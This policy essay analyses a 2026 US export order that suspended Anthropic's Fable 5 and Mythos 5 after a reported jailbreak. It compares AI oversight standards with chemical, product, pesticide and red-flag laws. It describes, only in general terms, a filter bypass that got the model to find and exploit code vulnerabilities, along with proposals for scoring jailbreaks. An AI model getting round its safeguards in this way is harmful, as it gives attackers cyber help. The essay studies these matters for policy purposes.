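On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organizations, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bringing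 back the model with weaker filters first makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who could use a model, and less about what its filters blocked.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

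Anthropic had also made several promises to the government, listed in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give officials early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), and set aside computing power for government research. SB 53 requires none of this. DW reports that Lutnick tied the lifting of the order to commitments from Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and fix them.

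### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export rules for civilian technology that also has military uses. It can control a product by publishing a regulation that applies to every exporter, usually after inviting public comment. It can also bypass that process by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a license for a certain kind of transaction.

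Such a letter does not formally ban anything, because the company can apply for a license. That option is useful to a chip maker with five customers in China, but much less so to a company with hundreds of millions of users, which cannot apply for a license for each foreign user.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. Neither requires a finding that a model could cause a catastrophe.

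The first ground is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the Secretary to control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", if necessary through interim controls such as informing a person that a license is required (FindLaw). Under subsection (a), several agencies identify technologies that are "essential to the national security" (U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). This process must include a period for public comment.

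The agencies therefore have to find that a technology is important, but not necessarily that it is dangerous. On the plainest reading, the Secretary may use an interim control before publishing a regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. It is unclear whether they had identified either Claude model.

The second ground, 15 CFR 744.22(b), does concern danger. It lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, the test does not specify how likely diversion must be or how strong the evidence must be. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But it calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented, since most foreigners have no connection to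 Russian or Chinese intelligence.

Semafor reports that officials also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the second ground better than a gap in Fable 5's filters does. It might justify cutting off that partner, but it is a weak reason to cut off everyone abroad, along with Anthropic's foreign staff.

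Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He contrasted "is informed" letters with applications for export licenses, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026). He may well be right about the second ground, but his answer does not address the first, under which other agencies help identify a technology before the Secretary controls it.

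### The evidence and the missing standard

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

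Anthropic later reported that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, as a safety margin, and it argued that Amazon's technique had reached only that margin.

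Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, and outsiders cannot compare them with Amazon's report. If the results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this help from attackers, because they could have used another model. In the cost-ratio rule, *e* would then be close to zero, and an action that prevents almost none of the harm is hard to justify at any probability.

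Officials could reply that they were worried about what the next jailbreak would unlock. Fable 5 contains the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, and someone had found a gap in its filters within days of its release. That concern is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast, and Anthropic could cite the long search for a universal jailbreak as evidence against that forecast.

The government's fullest account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who is quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The administration told Axios that the company had not responded seriously. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether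 Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it. Outsiders cannot settle either question without Amazon's report or a record of the conversations on 11 and 12 June.

Kessler told the House committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's office for testing AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove the order was groundless, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But it makes it more important to know whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter, and Kessler did not make that clear.

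Anthropic mainly objected to the standard of proof. It wrote that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company this way. That prediction holds if, as Anthropic believes, every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. But Lutnick never said publicly that a narrow jailbreak was enough to justify a recall, and he may have had other evidence.

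If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government recalled two models because of the kind of doubt that had led the company only to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the "evidentiary thresholds" his department had applied. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether other models had the same capability, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what would persuade them to lift the order. The members requested a reply by 26 June. An outsider would need this information to judge the decision, but Kessler's testimony in July supplied little of it.

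Anthropic conceded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

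The first question roughly measures uplift, with other AI models included in the baseline. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on it. The same four questions would work for a bypass of biology filters, although officials could not safely publish many of the answers. The proposal does not specify what score would justify a halt, and the companies drafting it would prefer a high one.

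Some observers suspected retaliation. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic as a national security* reports that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and that a judge later ruled the designation illegal. The dispute shows hostility in another department, but it is not evidence of Lutnick's motives. A written finding would have helped the public judge those motives better.

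### Is using a model an export?

If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The order therefore depended partly on whether letting someone type questions into a model counts as "releasing" it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such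 use under those rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Commerce Department could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because copying a model's abilities through its answers may be much easier than recovering source code.

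Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority plausible and separates three things it might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.
- **The answers.** The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build software for a cyberattack might qualify.
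- **Access to the model.** This is what Lutnick restricted, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

The second theory avoids the dispute over "release", because a user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to produce. The theory would fit biological and chemical weapons better, since the export rules already list particular pathogens and chemicals. Even then, it would more easily justify blocking certain answers than barring every foreigner from using the models, even for harmless tasks.

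In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless defends the order more firmly. Loveless argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern. On this view, an official who thinks a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous ability should stop the export first and settle the technical arguments later. This is a good argument for speed if the law applies, but it does not establish that ordinary use of a model is an export or justify keeping the restriction for 18 days without a written explanation.

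The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, which sued in Washington, D.C., on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's authority. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. If so, BIS could send another such letter before any judge has ruled on its legal basis. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested to the House committee that BIS could use its powers against other developers that ignored the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

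### The same facts under the FRONTIER Act bill

Jay Obernolte, one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. If it had been law in June, Lutnick could have used its emergency power only after making at least a preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk. A working cyber weapon might kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but a few minor software flaws could not plausibly do so. Lutnick would therefore have had to commit himself to something like Sacks's account of the facts.

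Anthropic's best evidence was its comparison with other models, but that might not have counted under the bill. The bill disregards information that the public can get from a source other than a foundation model, and all the models Anthropic used for comparison are foundation models. Anthropic could have argued instead that the weapons clause didn't apply, because it covers only assistance "that is not publicly available" and anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5. A court would have had to decide whether help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available, and the bill's text supports either answer.

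The procedure would also have been different:

| Step | In June 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Disputed | Notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time |
| Reasons | None given | A preliminary basis and a reasonably specific description of the source of the risk |
| Way out | Apply for a license | Stated conditions for lifting the order, and a description of any fix that would end the risk |
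| Hearing | None reported | On request by 22 June, with a decision within 30 days of the request |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | 27 July at the latest, unless a final order followed |
| Congress | Members had to ask for the facts | A copy of the order to four committees by 15 June |

These rules would have given Anthropic much better information but not necessarily a shorter shutdown. If the company had requested a hearing on 13 June, the decision might not have come until 13 July, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the order. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order rescinded, which would have required an answer within 14 days. Legion would have been worse off, because the bill would have kept Legion's claim about the department's authority out of court while the order was provisional.

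Rasser proposes a faster check, in which an independent agency would spend up to 72 hours testing the specific claim. The agency could then issue a temporary order and would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak would normally lead only to a fix and closer monitoring. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, so 72 hours is ambitious, but checking whether one technique works is far easier than evaluating a whole model. Under the bill, Lutnick could also have ordered Anthropic just to block one kind of security request until it improved the filter.

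It is harder to tell whether the bill would have barred the June letter altogether. Its exclusive-means clause covers any federal action that limits a frontier model wholly or substantially "on the ground that" the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The license requirement did limit Anthropic's deployment of its models, but Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence and technology essential to national security, and neither is the same as a catastrophic risk. Judging by the letter's wording, the clause would probably not have applied.

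Anthropic could have argued that the stated grounds were a pretext. Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon would have helped, because it suggests that officials acted on a fear of catastrophic attacks. Anthropic could have argued this and still called the fear unfounded, because the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. But it would have needed evidence of that reason, and the letter contained none. An official could therefore avoid the bill's limits more easily by not explaining his reasons. Congress could prevent this by applying the same requirements for reasons, time limits and hearings to any export order that stops a developer from offering a frontier model to the public.

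## How the rules compare with those for hazardous products and materials

In the United States, companies that sell chemicals or household appliances must report a serious danger once they have good evidence of it, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. But California, New York and Illinois don't require AI developers to file an incident report about a weapons capability until it has caused harm. American officials can also halt the sale of a dangerous pesticide or appliance. The laws that allow this resemble the FRONTIER Act bill and Anthropic's draft, but their meaning of "imminent" is easier to apply. The comparison is limited because officials can test a weedkiller by agreed methods and have farmers send it back, but they can do neither with a model whose weights are on the internet.

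### Reporting a danger before it causes harm

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA's guidance gives them 30 calendar days, up from 15 working days (about three weeks) until 2003. EPA acknowledges that the guidance is not binding, so a company that took the full 30 days to report an urgent danger might still be breaking the statute.

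EPA's *Reporting Requirements* defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of the seriousness and probability of the effect. Under guidance from EPA (2003), companies must report effects they infer from designed studies as well as those they observe directly, so a company with an alarming result in rats can't wait for a customer to fall ill before reporting it.

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act uses the same phrase about evidence. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or a product that presents an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death (Mayer Brown, 2026). The duty applies even if nobody has complained of an injury, and a report does not automatically lead to a recall (CPSC, *Duty To Report Questions*).

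*Section 1115.14* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company with unclear evidence may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a prompt and diligent investigation would have uncovered. SB 53 has no such presumption, so a company can argue that its 15 days to report begin only when it finishes a slow investigation.

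The standard of proof in both laws is close to the "reasonable belief" in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill. But an AI developer's duty depends on evidence that an incident has occurred, while a chemical maker's depends only on evidence of a risk, and a risk can be substantial without being likely. For example, one trial result left about a 13% chance that a model at least doubles a novice's success. A sensible person would not conclude from this that the model has that effect, but if the task were making a biological weapon, she could well conclude that a 13% chance is a substantial risk.

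The California laboratory got its trial result on day 0 and planned to release its model on day 21. If similar rules applied to it and day 0 were a Monday, the consumer-product deadline would normally fall no later than day 15, six days before the release. The chemical deadline would fall on day 30, nine days after the release. A legislature would do better to copy the consumer-product deadline, but it would also have to extend the duty to unreleased models, because section 15(b) covers only products already in commerce.

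Chemical law also makes individuals responsible for reporting. If a company has no internal procedure for passing on such information, EPA holds every employee and officer responsible for making sure the agency receives it. If the company has one, the people who manage its reporting are still personally liable. SB 53 doesn't require a biologist to warn the state, though it protects her if she chooses to.

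Even so, companies have stayed silent for years. EPA accused DuPont of repeatedly failing, between June 1981 and March 2001, to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make some Teflon products. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that this included a $10.25 million fine. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). EPA called the fine by far the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. But the law allowed fines of $25,000 a day, and later $27,500, so a single failure lasting the whole period would have exposed the company to about $180 million in fines.

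The consumer law has a similar record. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of portable air conditioners, told CPSC in November 2010 that it knew of only two fires and had stopped selling the product. It knew of at least 16 and was still selling, according to the Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Sentenced*. A woman died in 2016 after her air conditioner caught fire. The company, by then defunct, pleaded guilty in August 2025 and agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16,025,000. Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks* (2025) notes that the settlement suspended all but $100,000 of the penalty because the company could not pay. A judge added an $8 million criminal fine in April 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Royal Sovereign International, Inc*.

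SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is much smaller, although the large developers it covers are far richer than an importer of air conditioners. Higher fines would help only if somebody discovered that a company had failed to report. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would therefore work better if outside evaluators could see the same test results as the company.

### Lists of dangerous materials

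The danger of a chemical that people can turn into explosives depends largely on who buys it, so the rules focus on the buyer. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lists such chemicals and bars members of the public from having some of them above certain concentrations. National governments may license a few exceptions. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions in any listed chemical, even if the purchase was only attempted or the buyer is a business.

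A seller needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical is intended for making explosives illegally, for example because the customer cannot plausibly explain what he wants it for or refuses to show identification. The seller must report the transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, and may refuse the sale. The European Union's previous regulation, from 2013, required a report only "without undue delay".

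Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than reasonable belief, so an AI law that used it could require a developer to report a customer whose questions suggested that he was preparing a weapon. In the earlier example, police arrested a customer on day 40, before he could attack, and the three state laws required no report. Under a rule like Europe's, the company would have had to report him within a day of deciding that his conversations were suspicious, possibly weeks before the arrest.

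Such a rule would be harder to apply to conversations than to sales. Few people want a listed chemical in an odd quantity, but many students, doctors and novelists ask chatbots about diseases and poisons. A mistaken report would also expose someone's private conversations to the police. The EU regulation requires online marketplaces to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious sales, but states that this should not become a general duty to monitor. AI companies' weapons filters already scan conversations automatically, so a developer would probably find it easier to detect suspicious users than to decide which to report.

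European officials can add chemicals to the reporting list more easily than to the restricted list. The European Commission can expand the reporting list itself, after consulting industry and showing that the burden is unlikely to be disproportionate, but expanding the restricted list takes new legislation. A national government may restrict an unlisted chemical at once if it has reasonable grounds for believing that the chemical could be used for explosives, and the Commission has 60 days to overrule it. The FRONTIER Act bill has no comparable way to expand its coverage, since it would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

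The American government regulates several dozen organisms and toxins, called "select agents", that it considers severe threats to people, livestock or crops, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Laboratories generally have to register before they may possess one, and the people who will have access must pass a government background check. These rules apply because the agent is on the list, so officials don't have to show that a particular scientist is suspicious or that a particular vial could cause an outbreak. The laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, whether or not anyone falls ill. The proposed FRONTIER Act would treat stolen model weights in much the same way.

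The closest thing to a list in AI law is the computing threshold, which also applies without evidence of danger. But a model's operation count is a poor guide to its knowledge of biology, whereas a bacterium's species is a good guide to the disease it causes. Listing models by name would not work well either, because developers release new ones every few months and the government reviews the select agent list only every two years.

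Capability tests can cover a model that did not exist when the rule was written, but they are slow and often inconclusive. They also address weapons nobody has made yet, which no list of known organisms can include. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns such weapons. A legislature could use both approaches. A computing threshold or a list of sensitive data could trigger light duties, such as registration and theft reports, and a capability test could determine whether to restrict who may use the model.

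### Halting a pesticide, an appliance or a waste hazard

Congress has given officials several powers to stop a hazard quickly, and they require different amounts of proof:

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pesticide suspension | EPA | Serious harm is substantially likely before a hearing could finish | Provisional order in the FRONTIER Act bill |
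| Action against an imminently hazardous product | A federal judge | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Anthropic's draft |
| Hazardous waste order | EPA, or a federal judge at its request | Waste may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | The EU's power to evaluate a suspect model |

On 6 August 2024 EPA suspended all products containing DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. EPA (2024) described this as its first such emergency action in almost 40 years. The order in the Federal Register is based mainly on a study of pregnant rats. A daily dose of one milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in the fetuses, while ten times as much had no such effect on the mothers. EPA estimated that some farm workers were absorbing as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. In humans, these disturbances can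 permanently impair a child's brain development, and doctors would be unlikely to trace the problem to a weedkiller years later.

Pesticide law defines "imminent" by how long EPA's slower procedures take. To ban a pesticide permanently, EPA must go through a cancellation process, which CropLife's *EPA Issues Emergency Order to Stop Use of Pesticide DCPA* says can take several years if the manufacturer contests it. A hazard is imminent if continued use during that process would probably do more harm than good. Courts have interpreted this as a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the year or two that cancellation takes. To suspend a product before holding a quick hearing, EPA must also find that an emergency exists. One court took that to mean a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the three or four months that such a hearing would take.

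Under this approach, a biological attack a year away would be imminent compared with an 18-month cancellation hearing, but would not be an emergency compared with a four-month hearing. This definition wouldn't work in the current FRONTIER Act bill, because the bill contains no slower federal procedure for restricting a dangerous model. Representative Trahan's proposal to let officials order better safeguards would add one. A danger could then count as imminent if the last good chance to prevent the harm would pass before such an order took effect.

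Courts have told EPA to consider five things before it suspends a product: the severity of the harm, its immediacy, its probability, the product's benefits, and the quality of the information. This test is close to the cost-ratio rule, but it considers the quality of the evidence separately. For DCPA, EPA found that growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few substitutes, but that shoppers would hardly notice the loss. The FRONTIER Act bill's halt provisions don't expressly require the Secretary of Commerce to weigh a model's benefits.

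EPA also spent about a year discussing lesser restrictions with the manufacturer, AMVAC, and concluded that no practicable combination would remove the hazard. AMVAC had already stopped selling DCPA voluntarily, but growers still had supplies and EPA could not enforce the company's promise. The order therefore banned use as well as sale, and allowed distribution only to return the product to AMVAC. EPA published this reasoning with the order, whereas Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 contained no comparable explanation.

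A company can challenge an emergency pesticide suspension in a federal court immediately. The judge considers only whether EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the required procedures, much the same test that the FRONTIER Act bill would apply to a final order. The bill would generally bar court review for up to 45 days, but Congress can create an emergency power without such a delay, as it did in the pesticide law. EPA does have one advantage, because a pesticide needs a registration before anyone may sell it, and the manufacturer always bears the burden of showing that it deserves one. Frontier models need no such license, so a Secretary who halted one would have less reason to expect the developer to prove that it was safe.

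The DCPA case also shows how slow regulation can be. EPA demanded the thyroid study in 2013, moved to suspend a DCPA registration over the missing data in April 2022, and received the full results that August. It issued the emergency order two years later. If evidence about a language model took nine years to arrive, hardly anyone would still be using the model.

CPSC has to persuade a federal judge before it can use section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act against a product. It can ask the court to declare the product imminently hazardous, order a recall and seize the product (U.S. Code, *Imminent hazards*). In July 2026 the government used section 12 for the first time since 1987, against the Chinese manufacturer and seller of Lakkzoom water heaters, which people place in a tub or bucket. CPSC (2026) acknowledges that the government would have to prove its claims at trial by a preponderance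 of the evidence.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) alleges at least 235 fire-related incidents among more than 98,000 heaters sold, or about one for every 420. When CPSC plugged in three heaters out of water, flames emerged from each within about 70 seconds. Competing heaters that switch themselves off cost about the same. Customers had been reporting fires since late 2022, so the government evidently thinks a danger can still be "imminent" after more than three years.

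CPSC usually tries to negotiate a voluntary solution before it orders one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), and most companies would rather recall a dangerous product than fight. The long disuse of section 12 therefore does not show that its standard of proof is too high. Anthropic's draft would also send officials to a judge, and its success would depend partly on whether they had milder measures to try first.

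Hazardous waste law requires the least proof. Section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (*42 U.S.C. § 6973*) lets EPA sue on evidence that waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". An endangerment is only a threat of harm, and the word "may" means that EPA doesn't have to show that even the threat is certain. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument that the section applies only to emergencies, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1984). But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Meghrig* that the same words exclude waste that no longer threatens anyone.

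A case about mercury pollution in Maine shows why such a weak standard can be reasonable. Environmental groups sued Mallinckrodt, a chemical company, under another part of the waste law that uses the same words. They admitted that a clean-up might be unnecessary and asked for a study first. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that a reasonable prospect of serious, near-term harm was enough and upheld an order making the company pay for the study. An AI law could likewise use "may present" as the standard for requiring an independent test of a model, and demand stronger evidence before officials could halt the model.

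But section 7003 authorizes more than studies. EPA can issue its own orders after notifying the state, and a company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day under the U.S. Code. The government used the section heavily in its early years. Trilling (1981), in *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003*, counted 61 federal civil suits under the waste law, 59 of which alleged an imminent and substantial endangerment. The loose wording probably explains some of this heavy use, although officials also had few other ways to deal with old dumps. If Congress wrote "may present" into a power to halt AI models, it should not expect officials to reserve that power for rare emergencies.

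### Where the comparison breaks down

EPA could tell AMVAC which study to run, and any competent laboratory could repeat it. One standard test for heaters is to place them on softwood covered with two layers of tissue paper and check whether anything catches fire. Companies and officials know in advance what counts as a bad result, although these methods leave some doubt, since EPA still had to infer effects on children from effects on rats. Nobody has a comparable test for how much AI helps people make weapons. The largest public laboratory trial, with 153 people, could not establish whether AI helped or hindered them.

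A model's danger depends on whether the user is a beginner or an expert, what its filters block at the time and whether someone has trained it further, whereas a heater left out of water behaves the same way whoever plugs it in. An AI law that borrowed the phrase "reasonably supports the conclusion" would therefore have to specify which user and which version of the model the conclusion is about. Otherwise, one company might report what a beginner could do with the filters on, while another reported what an expert could do with them off.

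Product regulators can also learn from small accidents. CPSC had hundreds of reports about Lakkzoom heaters before it sued. The first clear evidence that a model can help with a mass-casualty weapon might be an attack that kills thousands. Early reports of test results are therefore more valuable for AI than for appliances, but officials will also have to act on forecasts more often.

A model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to change after release than a weedkiller. Anthropic could give every user of Claude Fable 5 a new filter at once, whereas EPA had to rely on growers to return their stocks. So officials have less need to withdraw a whole model if they can require a better filter.

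Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses that control. DCPA is bulky and farmers eventually use it up, but anyone can copy the weights indefinitely and run the model in private. Even an ordinary recall can fail if officials cannot reach the seller. Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026) suggests that a court victory over the heater companies may have little practical effect, because it is unclear whether they have any presence in the United States. Officials would have the same difficulty with a foreign developer and with everyone who had already downloaded its model.

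Suppose that suspending a model would prevent 80% of a $1 trillion harm if the model ran only on a company's servers, but only 2% after the weights were public. If the suspension costs $5 billion, the cost-ratio rule would justify it in the first case if the probability of the harm were above about 0.6%, and in the second only if it were above 25%. Officials therefore need the evidence before a developer releases downloadable weights. A 30-day reporting deadline like the one for chemicals would be nearly useless if the developer could publish the weights the day after a worrying test, so the law would also have to require a short wait between the report and the release.

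## How the rules compare with those for dangerous people and dangerous information

American courts generally require clear and convincing evidence before officials may lock a person up for a long time because of what he might do. Red flag gun laws let a judge take someone's guns on weaker proof, but only for a few weeks. Laws on dangerous information mostly apply to people who mean to help a criminal or know they are doing so. Both kinds of rules are relevant to AI, because companies have to decide which users to report to the police and a model helps an attacker by giving him information.

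### Warnings, commitment and detention

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That could mean warning the victim or calling the police. Psychiatrists had argued that they could not predict violence reliably. The court answered that they need only use ordinary professional skill, and that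 some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because lives might be saved. Justice William Clark, in dissent, expected patients to stop confiding in therapists and therapists to commit more patients to hospitals. In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Confining a patient requires more proof than warning others about him, because a warning invades his privacy but leaves him free. Longer confinement requires more proof still. Police in California can hold someone for a psychiatric assessment on probable cause, but only for 72 hours. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which concerned indefinite commitment to a mental hospital, the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence. It rejected the lower standard, a preponderance of the evidence, because a mistaken commitment would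 hurt the patient much more than a mistaken release would hurt the state. But it also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the next standard up, because psychiatrists can rarely be that certain that someone is dangerous.

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets a federal judge jail a defendant until trial if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors accused of running the Genovese crime family, argued that this punished him for crimes he had not committed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) by six votes to three. The majority relied heavily on the law's limits. The law applied only to people arrested for certain serious crimes, and they got a prompt hearing where they could have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. The judge had to give written reasons, and the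 defendant could appeal immediately.

### Red flag laws

Red flag laws are the closest parallel to the provisional and final orders in the FRONTIER Act bill. Florida passed its version in March 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland.

Only the police can apply for an order in Florida. A judge considers the application on the same or the next business day, without the gun owner present, and issues a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the owner poses a significant danger of injuring himself or others "in the near future" by having a gun. A full hearing must follow within 14 days, where the police must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence. A final order can last up to 12 months, and the police must prove the danger again to extend it. The owner can ask once during that time to have the order lifted, but he must prove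 that he is not dangerous.

In Florida, only the temporary order requires a near-term danger. That makes sense, because a near-term danger is the reason to act before the owner can respond. The FRONTIER Act bill uses "imminent" at both stages and does not clearly require stronger proof at the second.

The best evidence that these laws save lives concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson of Duke University and colleagues studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut and estimated in 2017 that every 10 to 20 removals had prevented one suicide. In 2024 they studied more than 4,500 people in four states and estimated that every 17 to 23 orders had prevented one. Neither study had a control group. The researchers counted the suicides that still occurred and used the known fatality rates of different methods to estimate how many more people would have died if they had kept their guns.

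Studies of whole populations have been less consistent. In 2018, Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen found that gun suicides in Indiana fell by 7.5% in the decade after its law took effect. They also found a drop in Connecticut, but an increase in suicides by other methods offset it. In 2022, Veronica Pear and colleagues found no measurable effect on gun violence in San Diego County.

Much less is known about mass shootings. April Zeoli and colleagues found that about 10% of 6,787 cases in six states involved a threat to kill at least three people. Nobody knows how many of these threats would have been carried out.

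### The base-rate problem

Even if only one gun removal in 10 or 20 prevents a suicide, that is a high rate for a prediction. It is high because a relative or a police officer has usually seen the person do something alarming, whereas an AI company starts with everybody who uses its product.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are really plotting an attack. A detector catches 99% of the plotters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 99 plotters. But 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users is about 100,000 people, so the chance that a flagged user is a plotter is

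99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%.

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million. If only one user were plotting, perhaps with a biological weapon, the original detector would still flag 100,000 innocent people to find him.

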